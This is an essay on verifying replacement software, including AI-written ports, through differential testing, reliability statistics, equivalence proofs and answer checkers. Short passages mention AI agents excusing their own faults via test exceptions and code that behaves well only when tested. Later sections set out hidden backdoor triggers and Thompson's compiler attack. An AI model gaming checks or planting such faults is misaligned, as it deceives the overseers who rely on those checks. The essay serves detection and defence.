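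The method needs parts that the tester can swap freely. This is usually possible with two C compilers for the same machine, or with a port whose functions keep their old interfaces. A successful kernel start is only weak evidence about code that the test never runs, such as a driver for hardware the test machine lacks.

### Four verdicts

With a short input and a likely location, the tester can compare each output with the specification and reach one of four verdicts.

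| Verdict | Example | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement wrong | Claude's compiler treats a large unsigned number as negative | Fix it and keep the short input as a permanent test |
| Reference wrong | A version of GCC finds that 1 is greater than 255 | Correct the reference if possible, then decide whether the replacement should copy the mistake |
| Specification ambiguous | Two passages of the C standard disagree about whether a value is defined | Ask whoever owns the specification, and write down the answer |
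| Difference harmless | One answer is P/(3√6) and the other is √6P/18 | Correct the comparison rule |

The GCC example is a real bug that Yang and colleagues found with Csmith. The version of GCC supplied with Ubuntu 8.04.1 gave this answer when the 1 was stored as a signed byte and the 255 as an unsigned byte. It did so at every optimisation level, so comparing GCC with and without optimisation would have missed the bug, and a correct replacement checked against it would have looked faulty.

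The two answers in the last row are equal, since multiplying the top and bottom of the first by √6 gives the second. They come from *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which describes an expert audit of six sets of physics questions for AI models. An automatic grader had given a model no marks for writing the correct rope tension in a different form.

Both systems can also be wrong in different ways, so the tester should check each output separately, even after finding a fault in one. The order of the checks can bias the result. In a review of coding tests, OpenAI had engineers form their own opinion from the task, the tests and the human solution before they read an AI's analysis. To reduce bias further, a tester can hide which output came from which system.

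### A third implementation as tie-breaker

If a third program does the same job, the tester can run it on the disputed input and provisionally blame the side whose output differs from the third program's. Yang and colleagues did this with three or more C compilers. A majority vote among the outputs always gave a clear answer, and they never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong output. They suggest this is because most compiler bugs are in the optimising stages, where each compiler uses its own internal form of the program.

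Other programs are less independent, as the student and AI experiments showed. If the same AI model writes the replacement and the tie-breaker, both may contain the same mistake and outvote a correct reference. A second translation of the old code inherits the reference's faults, so it will tend to agree with the reference even when the reference is wrong.

Chen and colleagues chose their standard more carefully. They used two newer compilers with as little optimisation as possible, and treated an output as correct only if both compilers gave it. Turning off optimisation reduces the risk of a wrong standard but doesn't remove it, because Yang and colleagues found 11 bugs in GCC and LLVM that produced wrong code even with optimisation off.

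A majority vote among programs can't settle an ambiguity in the specification. If the specification doesn't say whether "within 30 days" includes the thirtieth day, two programs that include it don't prove that a third is wrong to exclude it. When the input is short enough, the best way to decide may be to have a person work out the answer from the specification.

### The arithmetic of blame

The replacement causes most of the divergences early in a project, but not necessarily later. Let r be the reference's failure rate and p the replacement's. Assume that they never fail on the same input and that every divergence is a real error on one side. Divergences then occur at a rate of r + p, and the share that are the reference's fault is:

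r / (r + p)

If the reference and the replacement each fail on 1 input in 10,000, each causes half the divergences. If the replacement's failure rate falls to 1 in 1,000,000, the reference causes about 99% of them (0.0001 / 0.000101).

| Replacement's failure rate | Divergences per million inputs | Reference's fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,100 | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 200 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 101 | 99% |

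The reference fails on 100 inputs per million in all three rows. Trusting it automatically is a reasonable shortcut in the first row but a serious mistake in the last, where an AI agent that changed the replacement to match the reference on all 101 inputs would correct one error and introduce 100.

These figures are numbers of inputs rather than faults. The reference's 100 failures may all come from one fault, and grouping them would let the tester deal with them together.

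In Ansari and colleagues' audit, experts examined 152 cases from three of the question sets in which the grader had marked GPT-5.6-Sol wrong. They attributed 148 of them to the question, the official answer or the grader, and only four to the model. The model may still have been wrong in some of the 148, because the experts stopped checking a case once they found a faulty question or official answer. They also looked only at questions that the model had failed on every attempt, which is especially likely to happen with a strong model when the official answer is wrong.

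### Answer keys that proved wrong

An expert's answers can serve as a reference, like an old program, and they can be wrong too. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished theoretical physics calculations. A typical one would take a leading expert up to about a day. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first appeared to have got several wrong. When Chandra and colleagues went back to the experts, they found subtle errors in the human solutions, and in each case the corrected solution matched the model's answer. Astra's final score was 49 out of 50.

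Two other questions did not fully specify which conventions to use, so Chandra and colleagues accepted every convention the agents had used. A later model could still choose another valid convention and be marked wrong.

Rechecking only the answers that disagree can miss errors in the answer key. If Astra and an expert made the same mistake, their answers would agree and no one would have a reason to recheck them. Some of the experts used AI tools to solve their problems, which makes a shared mistake more likely. A tester with the resources should also recheck a random sample of the answers that agree.

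Software tests can also be faulty standards because they reject correct work. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks in which an AI has to fix a real problem in an open-source project. The tests came from the project developers' own fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. That is about 82 tasks, so at least 16% of the full set is seriously flawed.

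In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One test imported a function called get_annotation, which the developers had written but which wasn't in the task description. A solution whose function did the same job under a different name failed before the test checked anything. In another 18.8%, the tests required features beyond those in the description. One task described a single fault in a mathematics library, but its tests covered three, because the developers had fixed all three at once.

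OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, then withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 tasks are broken too. Some have the opposite fault, with tests so limited that an incomplete solution passes. Engineers judged this to be the main fault in 9.4% of the tasks, compared with 4.1% in the AI-assisted review. Checking only failed solutions would miss these tasks, because their tests let bad solutions pass.

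### Copying an old bug or recording a difference

When the reference is wrong, the right answer may still cause trouble for users. Suppose an old billing program rounds half a cent down, although the contract says to round up. Other systems have stored its totals for years, and a replacement that rounds up will produce invoices that don't match them.

It is usually safest to copy the old rounding first and correct it later as a separate, announced change. The comparison can then stay strict during the port, and if totals go wrong afterwards, the team knows which change to examine. Recorded requests can show how often the bug affects real users. Security flaws are an exception, so the Rust version of giflib had no reason to copy the fault that let the C library write outside its memory.

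Sometimes the specification changes to match the programs. The 1999 C standard didn't list the remainder of the smallest integer divided by −1 as undefined, and arithmetically the remainder is 0. But most compilers treated the operation as undefined, according to Yang and colleagues, and the next version of the standard did too.

If the team decides to keep a difference, the harness needs an exception that covers only that difference. For the billing program, it might allow the new total to be exactly one cent higher when the exact amount ends in half a cent. An exception for every one-cent difference would also hide a new tax error. The record should include the short input, both outputs, the reason and the name of the person who approved it.

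The AI agent that wrote the replacement shouldn't be able to approve exceptions, because it could use them to excuse its own faults, as the worker agents did with comments in Heumann's game project.

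## Working out how much agreement proves

Once engineers have fixed every fault the harness can find, it will run thousands of tests without reporting a divergence. The number of clean tests puts an upper limit on how often the two systems differ, but only under certain assumptions.

### The rule of three

Let d be the *divergence rate*, the probability that a randomly chosen input makes the two systems differ. One test then shows agreement with probability 1 − d, and n independent tests all show agreement with probability (1 − d)ⁿ. If d is large, a long clean run is very unlikely. The limit is the value of d at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

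(1 − d)ⁿ = 0.05

n ln(1 − d) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small d, ln(1 − d) is close to −d, so:

d ≈ 3/n

By the *rule of three*, if n independent tests produce no divergence, the divergence rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. For 99% confidence, the limit is 4.6/n.

Regehr's roughly 200,000 clean tests of Claude's compiler give an upper limit of 3/200,000, or 0.0015%, on the rate of divergence. A service with the same test record that handles ten million requests a day could have up to 150 divergences daily. Lowering that limit to one a day would take 30 million clean tests, about the number of GIF files Google used to check its port of giflib.

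The figure of 150 is an upper limit, not an estimate, and the true number may be zero. The 95% means that a replacement whose divergence rate is above the limit has less than a 5% chance of a clean run. It doesn't mean that this replacement has a 95% chance of being below the limit, because that chance also depends on how good such replacements usually are.

Any edit can add a fault, so only tests run since the last edit count as evidence. If an AI agent submits many versions, one can still pass every test by luck, so the tester should choose one version before running the final tests on fresh inputs.

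### How the assumptions fail

The rule assumes that the tests resemble real use. Suppose one kind of request makes up a tenth of the service's traffic but only one in 1,000 of the tests. The 200,000 tests then include 200 requests of that kind, so the limit on its divergence rate is 3/200, or 1.5%. The service receives a million such requests a day, so up to 15,000 of them could diverge. The tester can find gaps like this in the tests by calculating a separate limit for each kind of request. If a kind never appears in the tests, they put no limit on its divergence rate.

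The test outcomes also need to be independent. Suppose a fuzzer makes 200,000 inputs by changing each of 1,000 original files in 200 small ways. If all the variants of a file tend to pass or fail together, the run provides little more evidence than 1,000 independent tests, and the limit rises from 0.0015% to about 0.3%. Programs that keep information between requests cause a similar problem. If the replacement leaks memory and crashes after 50,000 requests, a harness that restarts it before every test will never trigger the crash.

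*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, by Salako and Muhammad (2025), cites work in which even weak dependence between test outcomes significantly affected the conclusions. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that, for a sufficiently cautious assessor, a growing run of successes can eventually reduce confidence in the system. This can happen because, if successes tend to follow successes, a very long clean run may be a single lucky spell.

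Finally, the rule limits divergences, not errors. When the replacement is wrong, either the outputs differ or the reference gives the same wrong answer. If e is the replacement's error rate and r is the reference's, then:

e ≤ d + r

If the reference is wrong on one input in 10,000, the service could return 1,000 wrong answers a day that no comparison would show, in addition to the 150 possible divergences. Running more tests reduces d but not r.

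### Failure rates too low to test

Some software has to be far more reliable than a web service. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, considered systems such as aircraft controls, which may need a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight, or one failure in about ten billion hours. A single copy of such a system would run for about 1.1 million years on average before its first failure, and even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take 114 years to appear.

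The rule of three gives a similar answer. To show that a system fails less than once in a billion hours, a tester needs three billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years of running one copy.

Software can often run faster in a test than in use. Suppose a program runs once a second in service, or 3,600 times an hour. One failure in a billion hours is one in 3.6 trillion runs, so the tester needs about 11 trillion clean tests. At 1,000 tests a second this takes 342 years, but at a million a second, spread over many machines, it takes about four months. So for a small function that stores no data between runs, enough computers could run the required number of tests. A system whose behaviour depends on hours of earlier events is much harder to speed up. The tests would also have to resemble real use extremely closely, and the reference would have to be almost perfect, since its own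 errors add to the limit.

Another idea is to remove bugs one at a time, measure how quickly the failure rate falls, and extrapolate. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure rate had fallen from 98% of inputs to 0.08% over six versions. If the trend continued, engineers would have to remove 17 bugs to reach one failure in a billion hours. They assumed that the program handled only one input a minute in service and that the tests ran 1,000 times as fast. Finding the last bug would still take 42 years on average.

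Adding more versions of the program seems to offer a way out. Suppose three versions each fail on one run in a million, and the system uses the majority's answer. It fails only if at least two versions fail on the same run. If their failures are independent, the probability of this is about:

3p² = 3 × (10⁻⁶)² = 3 × 10⁻¹²

At 3,600 runs an hour, the system's failure probability is about one in 100 million per hour, even though each version could be tested directly. But this figure holds only if the versions fail independently, which the experiments with student and AI-written programs contradict. Butler and Finelli show that without independence, the hourly failure probability could be anywhere from zero to about 1%.

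Running the versions together and counting the failures they share can fail to reveal that they aren't independent, even in a very long test. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the versions were independent, any two would fail together about once in ten billion hours. Suppose they actually fail together once in ten million hours, which is 1,000 times as often. A test lasting 100 years would still have about a 92% chance of showing no shared failures, and the tester might wrongly conclude that the versions were independent.

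The tester has to measure the rate of shared failures directly, which takes as long as testing the whole system. Butler and Finelli conclude that experiments can disprove independence in fairly unreliable software but can never confirm it in extremely reliable software.

Testers can still measure more ordinary failure rates. To show that a system fails less than once in 10,000 hours, a tester needs 30,000 hours of running without a failure, which takes about six weeks with 30 copies running at once. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case.

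### Using evidence from before the tests

One reply to Butler and Finelli is that testers usually know something about the software before they test it, such as how the developers worked, how earlier versions performed, or which parts have a proof of correctness. *Bayesian inference* combines this knowledge with test results. The assessor starts with a *prior distribution*, which gives a probability to every possible failure rate, and each test without a failure shifts probability towards the lower rates.

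The simplest prior treats every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After n clean tests, the probability that the next m will also succeed is:

(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

After 4,602 clean tests, the probability that the next 46 tests also succeed is 99%. However, few assessors could defend every detail of this prior, and those details affect the probability.

With *conservative Bayesian inference*, the assessor states only a few beliefs, such as the probability that the failure rate is below one in 10,000. The method then uses whichever prior gives the worst prediction while still fitting those beliefs. Salako and Muhammad tried this with a few probabilities taken from the equal-likelihood prior. To make the same claim about the next 46 runs, the assessor needed between 39,000 and 47,000 clean tests. This was about ten times as many as with the full equal-likelihood prior, because nobody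 had any evidence for the rest of that prior and the conservative method left it out.

Salako and Muhammad also describe what to do after a failure. Earlier work by Littlewood and Wright found that keeping the failure in the record and assuming the fix changed nothing is more cautious than restarting the count after the fix. With the simple prior, one failure raises the total number of tests needed from 4,602 to 9,229.

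Prior evidence helps most when it suggests that the software may have no faults at all. Suppose the assessor is 90% sure of this, and let u be the probability that a faulty version would pass n tests. After n clean tests, the probability that the next n will also be clean is:

(0.9 + 0.1u²) / (0.9 + 0.1u)

The lowest possible value is about 97%, when u is about 0.49, so the worst case is a faulty version with a roughly even chance of passing the tests. A much worse version would probably have failed already, and a much better one would probably pass the next tests too.

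For the service, the same method gives at least a 91% probability of handling a day's ten million requests without a failure after 200,000 clean tests. Under the rule of three, there could still be 150 divergences. Most of that 91% comes from the assessor's original 90%, so the result depends on how good the evidence for that 90% is. A single failure would prove that the software has a fault, and if the assessor has stated no other beliefs, the worst-case probability would fall to zero.

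### When the new system is probably better than the old

Assessors often rely on the belief that a new system is at least as good as the one it replaces. In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) worked out how strongly this belief supports claims about the new system's reliability. In one example, the assessor is 99% sure that the old system fails on no more than one request in 1,000, and 90% sure that the new system is no worse. The table gives the highest average failure rate for the new system that is consistent with these beliefs after a given number of tests without a failure. In the last column, the assessor also believes there is a 50% chance that the old system has no faults.

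| Clean tests of the new system | Old system's faults unknown | Old system has a 50% chance of no faults |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0051 | 0.0047 |
| 1,000 | 0.00104 | 0.00036 |
| 10,000 | 0.0010 | 0.000037 |

In the middle column, the result never falls below 0.001, no matter how many tests the new system passes, because 0.001 is the best rate the assessor has claimed for the old system. If the assessor allows some chance that the old system is perfect, the result can fall below 0.001, because the new system may then be perfect too.

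Littlewood and colleagues show that using everything known about the old system's failure rate as the prior for the new one is too optimistic, even if the new system is certain to be at least as good. In one of their examples, the ordinary calculation gives an average failure rate of about 0.00008 after 10,000 tests without a failure, but the worst case that fits the same beliefs is 0.00014.

The new system may improve on the old one only where the old one was terrible. For example, the old system might fail on one request in ten and the new one on one in 10,000. A few dozen clean tests would probably rule out the higher rate, but a system with the lower rate would still pass 10,000 tests in a row 37% of the time. Tests can therefore easily miss the new system's failures.

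### Faults placed on purpose

All of these calculations treat failures as accidents. Suppose instead that somebody has written the replacement to misbehave when a 64-bit input has one particular value. There are about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ such values, so the probability that 200,000 random tests include the right one is:

200,000 / 2⁶⁴ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁴

That is about one chance in 10¹⁴. Even at a billion tests a second, trying every value would take 585 years.

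The rule of three is still correct here, because the divergence rate is far below 0.0015%. If the service's ten million daily requests were random, they would trigger the fault about once every five billion years. But a person who knows the value can send it on the first day, so a low divergence rate is reassuring only if nobody is choosing inputs to cause a failure.

Accidental bugs are easier to find than deliberately hidden ones because they tend to lie near boundaries, such as zero, the largest number a format can hold or the size of a buffer. A tester can try every power of two that fits in 64 bits, along with the numbers on either side, in fewer than 200 tests. Many accidental bugs also affect a wide range of inputs, as when Claude's compiler mishandled unsigned numbers above the signed limit. An author who wants to hide a fault can choose a trigger value that is far from any boundary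 and has no special meaning.

Measuring branch coverage may still help, because a branch that runs only for the secret value will show up as untested. A person or another program must then notice that the branch has no good reason to exist. An author able to recognise a test could also make the program behave well only during testing.

### Compiling a compiler twice

When a compiler secretly adds harmful code to other programs, a slow trusted program can expose the fault without anybody finding the secret input. Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, made this attack famous in his 1984 lecture "Reflections on Trusting Trust".

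Thompson altered a C compiler to recognise two programs. When it compiled the Unix login program, it added a secret way in. When it compiled its own source code, it added both alterations to the new compiler. Thompson could then remove every trace of the attack from the source code. Anyone who read the source would find nothing wrong, and recompiling it with the altered compiler would put the attack back.

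Comparing the altered compiler with an honest one on random programs is very unlikely to reveal the attack, since a random program will almost never look like the login program or the compiler. Wheeler (2005), in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, describes a different comparison. The tester has the suspect compiler as a compiled file, its supposed source code, and a second compiler to trust. In the simplest case, the suspect compiler's developers built it by having it compile its own source. The test then works as follows:

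1. As a preliminary check, use the suspect compiler to compile its own source. The result should be identical to the suspect file. If it isn't, the tester has not yet reproduced the original build and should sort that out first.
2. Use the trusted compiler to compile the suspect compiler's source. This produces an intermediate compiler.
3. Use the intermediate compiler to compile the same source again. This produces a final compiler.
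4. Compare the final compiler with the suspect file, bit for bit.

The intermediate compiler's machine code will differ from the suspect file, because two compilers rarely translate a program in the same way, but it should behave as the source code describes. If the suspect compiler is unaltered, it behaves that way too. Both should therefore produce exactly the same file when they compile the same source, so the final compiler should match the suspect file. If the suspect file contains a hidden alteration, the two files will differ, because the suspect compiler takes no part in steps 2 and 3 and cannot copy the alteration into the final compiler.

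This method avoids the sampling problem because it needs only one input, the compiler's source code. The bit-for-bit comparison covers every instruction in the suspect file, including those that would run only for a secret trigger, so the tester doesn't need to know the trigger or set it off.

The trusted compiler can be very slow and produce slow programs. It only has to compile one program correctly, so it can leave out most optimisations and any language features that program doesn't use. This makes it easier to check and perhaps to prove correct. In his later dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009), Wheeler suggests that the compiler's owner could keep it secret, which would make it very hard for an attacker to prepare for it.

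The conclusion depends on several assumptions:

- The trusted compiler, the computer it runs on and the comparison tool must not contain the same hidden alteration. They can have other faults, as long as those don't affect this test.
- The trusted compiler must give the source code the same meaning that its authors intended, including any non-standard language features it uses.
- The suspect compiler must be deterministic, and the tester must use the same settings, libraries and other inputs as the original build. A date stored in the compiled file is enough to cause a mismatch.

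Correlated failures matter less here than in ordinary comparison testing. Two compilers may well share an accidental bug, but an honest compiler is very unlikely to accidentally add the same elaborate back door as a corrupted one. The dissertation accepts that both compilers could mistranslate the source in the same way and that the test would then miss the error. It argues that this is rare in mature compilers and doesn't undermine a test designed to catch deliberate attacks.

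Wheeler first tried the method on tcc, a small C compiler, with GCC as the trusted compiler. The files didn't match, but neither difference came from an attack. tcc had a bug in how it converted 8-bit numbers, which made it choose a longer instruction than necessary for some small constants. It also stored 10-byte numbers in 12-byte spaces without setting the two spare bytes. After Wheeler changed the source to avoid both problems, the files matched exactly. A mismatch therefore needs investigation before anyone calls it an attack. In his dissertation, Wheeler later applied the method to GCC itself and to a compiler known to be corrupted, and the method detected the corruption as expected.

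A match shows only that the compiled file corresponds to its source code. If an AI writes a compiler whose source code contains a back door, both builds will contain it and the files will still match. To find it, somebody has to review the source or use an equivalence proof that covers every input.

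## Using proofs and answer checkers where samples fall short

An *equivalence proof* is a machine-checked argument that two programs agree on every input of a stated kind. It covers inputs that no sample is likely to contain, including a secret value that a malicious author chose. An *answer checker* tests each answer directly, so it needs no reference.

### Proving that two programs agree

Suppose a reference computes the remainder when x is divided by 8, and a faster replacement computes x & 7, which keeps the last three binary digits of x. Every non-negative whole number is a multiple of 8 plus the number formed by its last three binary digits. The number formed by those digits is at most 7, so it is the remainder. This proof covers every non-negative x, and it is just as short for 64-bit numbers as for 8-bit ones.

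Software can do much of this reasoning. It writes each program's output as a formula in x, then uses a *solver*, a tool that searches for values satisfying a set of conditions, to look for an x at which the formulas differ. If the solver proves that no such x exists, the programs are equivalent. Any x it finds is a *counterexample*. If x can be negative, −1 is a counterexample here, because in C the remainder of −1 after division by 8 is −1, but −1 & 7 is 7.

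The solver works from the code, so finding a rare fault doesn't depend on luck. If a replacement misbehaves on a single 64-bit value, its code must check for that value, and the solver can usually work out the value from the check. An author could make this harder by having the code check a cryptographic hash of the input, a scrambled version that nobody knows how to reverse. The solver would then probably run out of time, and the tester should treat that as no evidence rather than as a pass.

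Exact equality is too strict where the reference's behaviour is undefined. Lopes and Regehr give an example in *Alive2 Part 1* with two 16-bit functions. The first returns x / y. The second returns 8888 if y is 0, and x / y otherwise. Division by zero is undefined in the first function, so any result is acceptable there, and the second function is a valid replacement for the first. The first can't replace the second, because it doesn't guarantee 8888 when y is 0. This one-way relation is called *refinement*. The replacement must match the reference wherever the reference's behaviour is defined, and must add no undefined behaviour of its own.

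### Checking each translation instead of the translator

The developers of CompCert proved the central stages of their compiler correct for every program. In *Translation Validation* (1998), Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman point out that any change to such a compiler means redoing the proof, which discourages improvements. They instead leave the compiler unproved and check each translation it produces. An analyser compares the source with the translation and produces either a proof or a counterexample. A second program, simple enough to verify almost by reading it, then checks the proof.

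Checking each translation separately suits AI-written code, because nobody can prove that a language model always translates correctly. A failed check can also be easy to handle. *A formally verified compiler back-end* (2009) explains that a compiler can discard an optimisation that fails validation and keep the original code. A team replacing a system function by function can likewise keep the old version of any function whose replacement lacks a proof.

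No method can determine equivalence for every pair of programs, and loops are a common obstacle. According to *Gauntlet* (2020), which concerns compilers for network devices, validators for general-purpose languages need human help with loops or raise more false alarms than compiler developers will tolerate. *Alive2* (Lopes, Lee and colleagues, 2021), a validator for the LLVM compiler, avoids false alarms but follows each loop for only a limited number of iterations, so it misses faults that first appear in later ones.

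Lopes and colleagues ran Alive2 on LLVM's own test suite, which LLVM was passing, and found 47 new bugs. Lopes and Regehr explain that many of those tests are crude. A test of an optimisation that replaces division with a shift might check only that the output contains a shift instruction. Alive2 instead compares the code's behaviour before and after the optimisation.

Some of the bugs came from disagreements about LLVM's rules. Lopes and colleagues found at least five possible meanings for one combination of features, and different parts of the compiler used several of them. A proof needs one exact meaning for each instruction, so writing the proof can expose gaps in a specification that developers have worked around for years.

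AI has made more difficult proofs practical. Liao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean*, use language models to write proofs in Lean, a language with a small trusted core that checks every step. In a test on 148 LLVM optimisations, their system proved all 74 valid ones and refuted 73 of the 74 invalid ones. The proofs included ten for optimisations on which Alive2 had run out of time, and others that hold for numbers of any width, which Alive2 can't handle. *Foundational Refinement Proofs for EVM Bytecode, at the Price of Tokens* (2026) reports machine-checked proofs for every compiled blockchain contract in its tests.

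### Heimdall and the Linux kernel

eBPF programs are small extensions that run inside the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, for tasks such as filtering network traffic. Linux checks their memory use before loading them but doesn't check whether they do their job. In *HEIMDALL* (Dasu, Santra and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent translates these programs from C into Rust, and a checker compares each translation with the original.

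Both versions compile to the same instruction set, so Heimdall compares the compiled programs. It runs each one with symbols in place of numbers and follows every path through the code. One example counts how often each process reads data, and it has two paths:

- If the process already has a count v, store v + 1.
- If it has no count, store 1.

Heimdall builds the same kind of list for the Rust version. A solver then looks for a starting table and a process that would leave the two programs with different final tables. It also checks for differences in return values and emitted events in the same way.

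Using Claude Opus 4.6, Heimdall proved 109 of 115 translations equivalent to the originals, at an average cost of about $3 each. It proved parts of three more, and the last three were too large for it to reach a verdict. On a harder set of 51 programs, the same model was also tested without Heimdall. All of its translations compiled and Linux accepted 49, but only 11 were equivalent to the originals. With Heimdall's feedback, 50 were equivalent. Across all the models in this comparison, more than a quarter of the equivalence failures arose because the two versions kept data in different kinds of storage, which is not necessarily harmful.

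The proofs assume that every call to a Linux helper function succeeds and that unset memory contains zeros. Many of the C programs ignored failed calls, and some sent out unset memory. Without these assumptions, a Rust version that corrected such a mistake would fail the comparison. But with them, a translation that responds wrongly to a failed call can still pass.

When the solver finds a difference, an AI model judges which version is wrong. Dasu and colleagues found nine bugs in the C programs this way, and developers have fixed eight. One program copied 4,096 bytes for every filename, however short, which exposed the kernel memory next to the filename.

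A mistake in Heimdall's own model of the instructions could make a false proof look valid. Dasu and colleagues looked for such mistakes with differential testing:

- They compared 43 instructions with rbpf, a separate interpreter, on 200 random inputs each. All 43 agreed, and the work also turned up a bug in rbpf that its developers later fixed.
- They compared ten network programs with the Linux kernel itself on 200 packets each, and found no differences.
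- They made 119 small changes that altered a program's behaviour, and the checker caught every one.

Sampling therefore still matters, but for testing the checker instead of each translation. By the rule of three, an instruction that passes 200 tests without an error could still have an error rate as high as about 1.5%, so a mistake on rare values could remain. More tests would be worthwhile because every later proof relies on the same model.

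### LARK and GPU kernels

In *LARK* (Zhang, Nie and colleagues, 2026), AI agents write Lean proofs that a GPU kernel computes the same function as its PyTorch reference. Before any kernel arrives, human experts settle a definition of each GPU instruction and test it on real hardware. A conventional program then uses these definitions to turn the kernel into a description in Lean. The proof has three parts:

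1. Between points where threads wait for one another, no thread writes to memory that another is using.
2. An agent's division of the kernel into manageable segments computes the same thing as the whole kernel.
3. The segments together compute what the PyTorch program does.

If an agent writes an invalid proof, Lean will reject it. Proofs can therefore help with faults that tests easily miss. For example, Zhang and colleagues describe a matrix kernel that lacks an instruction to make its threads wait, so one thread may overwrite data that another is still reading. The kernel can still pass every test if the threads on a particular GPU happen to finish in the right order.

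| Kernels | AI model | Proved | The rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 single operations, each in three GPU languages | GLM 5.3 | 10, 10 and 9 | The proofs ran out of attempts or budget |
| 5 combined operations | Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 | None |
| 10 from published libraries | GLM 5.3 or Claude Opus 5.5 | 9 | One had a data race |
| 42 with a planted fault | GLM 5.3 | 0 | LARK rejected all 42 |

A missing proof isn't evidence of a fault, so the reason for a rejection matters. On the single operations, two weaker models proved only three of the 12 kernels in each language, and no model proved one particular type of convolution in any language. Of the 42 planted faults, 11 failed LARK's initial checks, 10 broke the rule about shared memory and three needed an assumption that the task didn't allow. For the other 18, an AI analyst concluded that the kernel computed the wrong function. The analyst is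 less reliable than Lean, because in other runs it called a correct kernel faulty three times before a second AI analyst overruled it.

The data race was in a published softmax kernel. One thread reads a neighbouring value that another thread may be writing, then discards what it read. The output is correct either way, so comparing outputs would never reveal the race. Zhang and colleagues also had to adapt the library kernels, for example by treating a 64-bit index as 32 bits, so most of the proofs don't apply exactly to the published code.

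### What exact arithmetic leaves out

LARK proves equivalence under exact arithmetic, which assumes the computer stores every number perfectly. This avoids the rounding differences that make an optimised kernel hard to compare with its reference, but it also misses faults caused by rounding or overflow.

Softmax of the row (100, 100) is (1/2, 1/2). A kernel that directly follows the definition computes e¹⁰⁰, which is about 2.7 × 10⁴³. The largest 32-bit floating-point number is about 3.4 × 10³⁸, so the kernel gets infinity, divides infinity by infinity and returns an invalid value. To avoid this, other kernels first subtract the largest entry in the row, which leaves the exact answer unchanged. The two kinds of kernel are equivalent in exact arithmetic, so a proof that assumes exact arithmetic could certify either one.

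The same applies to GPT-5.5's variance kernel, whose formula was algebraically correct but magnified rounding errors. Even the plain averaging formula, whose only fault is overflow, is correct in exact arithmetic. Zhang and colleagues leave these questions to tests on a real GPU. Once a proof has ruled out algebraic mistakes, those tests can focus on very large and very small numbers, and on sums in which nearly equal terms cancel. LARK also assumes unlimited memory, so it doesn't rule out a kernel that writes past the end of its arrays.

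### Faults that a proof carries over

If the reference gives a wrong answer on one input in 10,000, so does a replacement with a complete equivalence proof.

Dasu and colleagues saw this happen when they tested Heimdall on 34 small programs, 16 of which contained a planted bug. Heimdall reported 13 of the bugs and raised no false alarms on the 18 correct programs. In one of the three programs it missed, the C code should have sent a 16-byte public record but sent 32 bytes, including private kernel addresses. The AI agent copied this behavior, and Heimdall correctly proved the two versions equivalent. If the agent had sent only the public record, the two versions would have differed and Heimdall would have reported the leak.

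The best protection is a reference simple enough for a person to check. An equivalence proof makes this easier, because nobody has to run the reference, so its speed doesn't matter.

### Checking an answer without recomputing it

Some answers are much easier to check than to find. Finding two factors of 8,051 takes some work, but anyone can multiply 83 by 97 to confirm that they are factors. In 1989 Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan developed this idea into a theory of *program checkers*. A checker examines a program's answer to one input. It must almost always accept if the program is correct on every input, and almost always reject if that answer is wrong. It must also take much less time than solving the problem, so it can't just repeat the work.

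Rūsiņš Freivalds had already found a test of this kind for matrix multiplication in 1977. Suppose a solver claims that C is the product of two n-by-n matrices A and B. The checker picks a random list r of n zeros and ones and compares A(Br) with Cr. If C = AB, they are always equal. For example:

A = [1 2; 3 4], B = [5 6; 7 8], AB = [19 22; 43 50]

Suppose the solver returns 51 instead of 50. There are four possible choices of r:

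| r | A(Br) | Cr | Error found? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | No |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | No |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Yes |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Yes |

The test finds any wrong product at least half the time. Let D = AB − C. If C is wrong, some entry D[i, j] is not zero. Row i of Dr is:

(Dr)[i] = D[i, j]·r[j] + s

Here s depends only on the other entries of r. Once those are fixed, the row equals s if r[j] is 0 and s + D[i, j] if r[j] is 1. These two values are different, so at most one of them is zero, and each is equally likely. The chance of missing the error is therefore at most 1/2. With 20 independent choices of r, it is at most:

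2⁻²⁰ ≈ 1 in 1,050,000

Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices the ordinary way takes a billion multiplications. One round of the test takes about three million, so 20 rounds take about 6% as many.

This guarantee is stronger than the one from a clean sample because Freivalds' test checks the specific answer received, however unusual the input. The randomness is in r. The checker must choose r after receiving C, because a solver that knew r would be (1, 0) could put anything in C's second column. With rounded numbers, A(Br) and Cr may differ slightly even when C is right, so the comparison needs a tolerance, which can let small errors pass.

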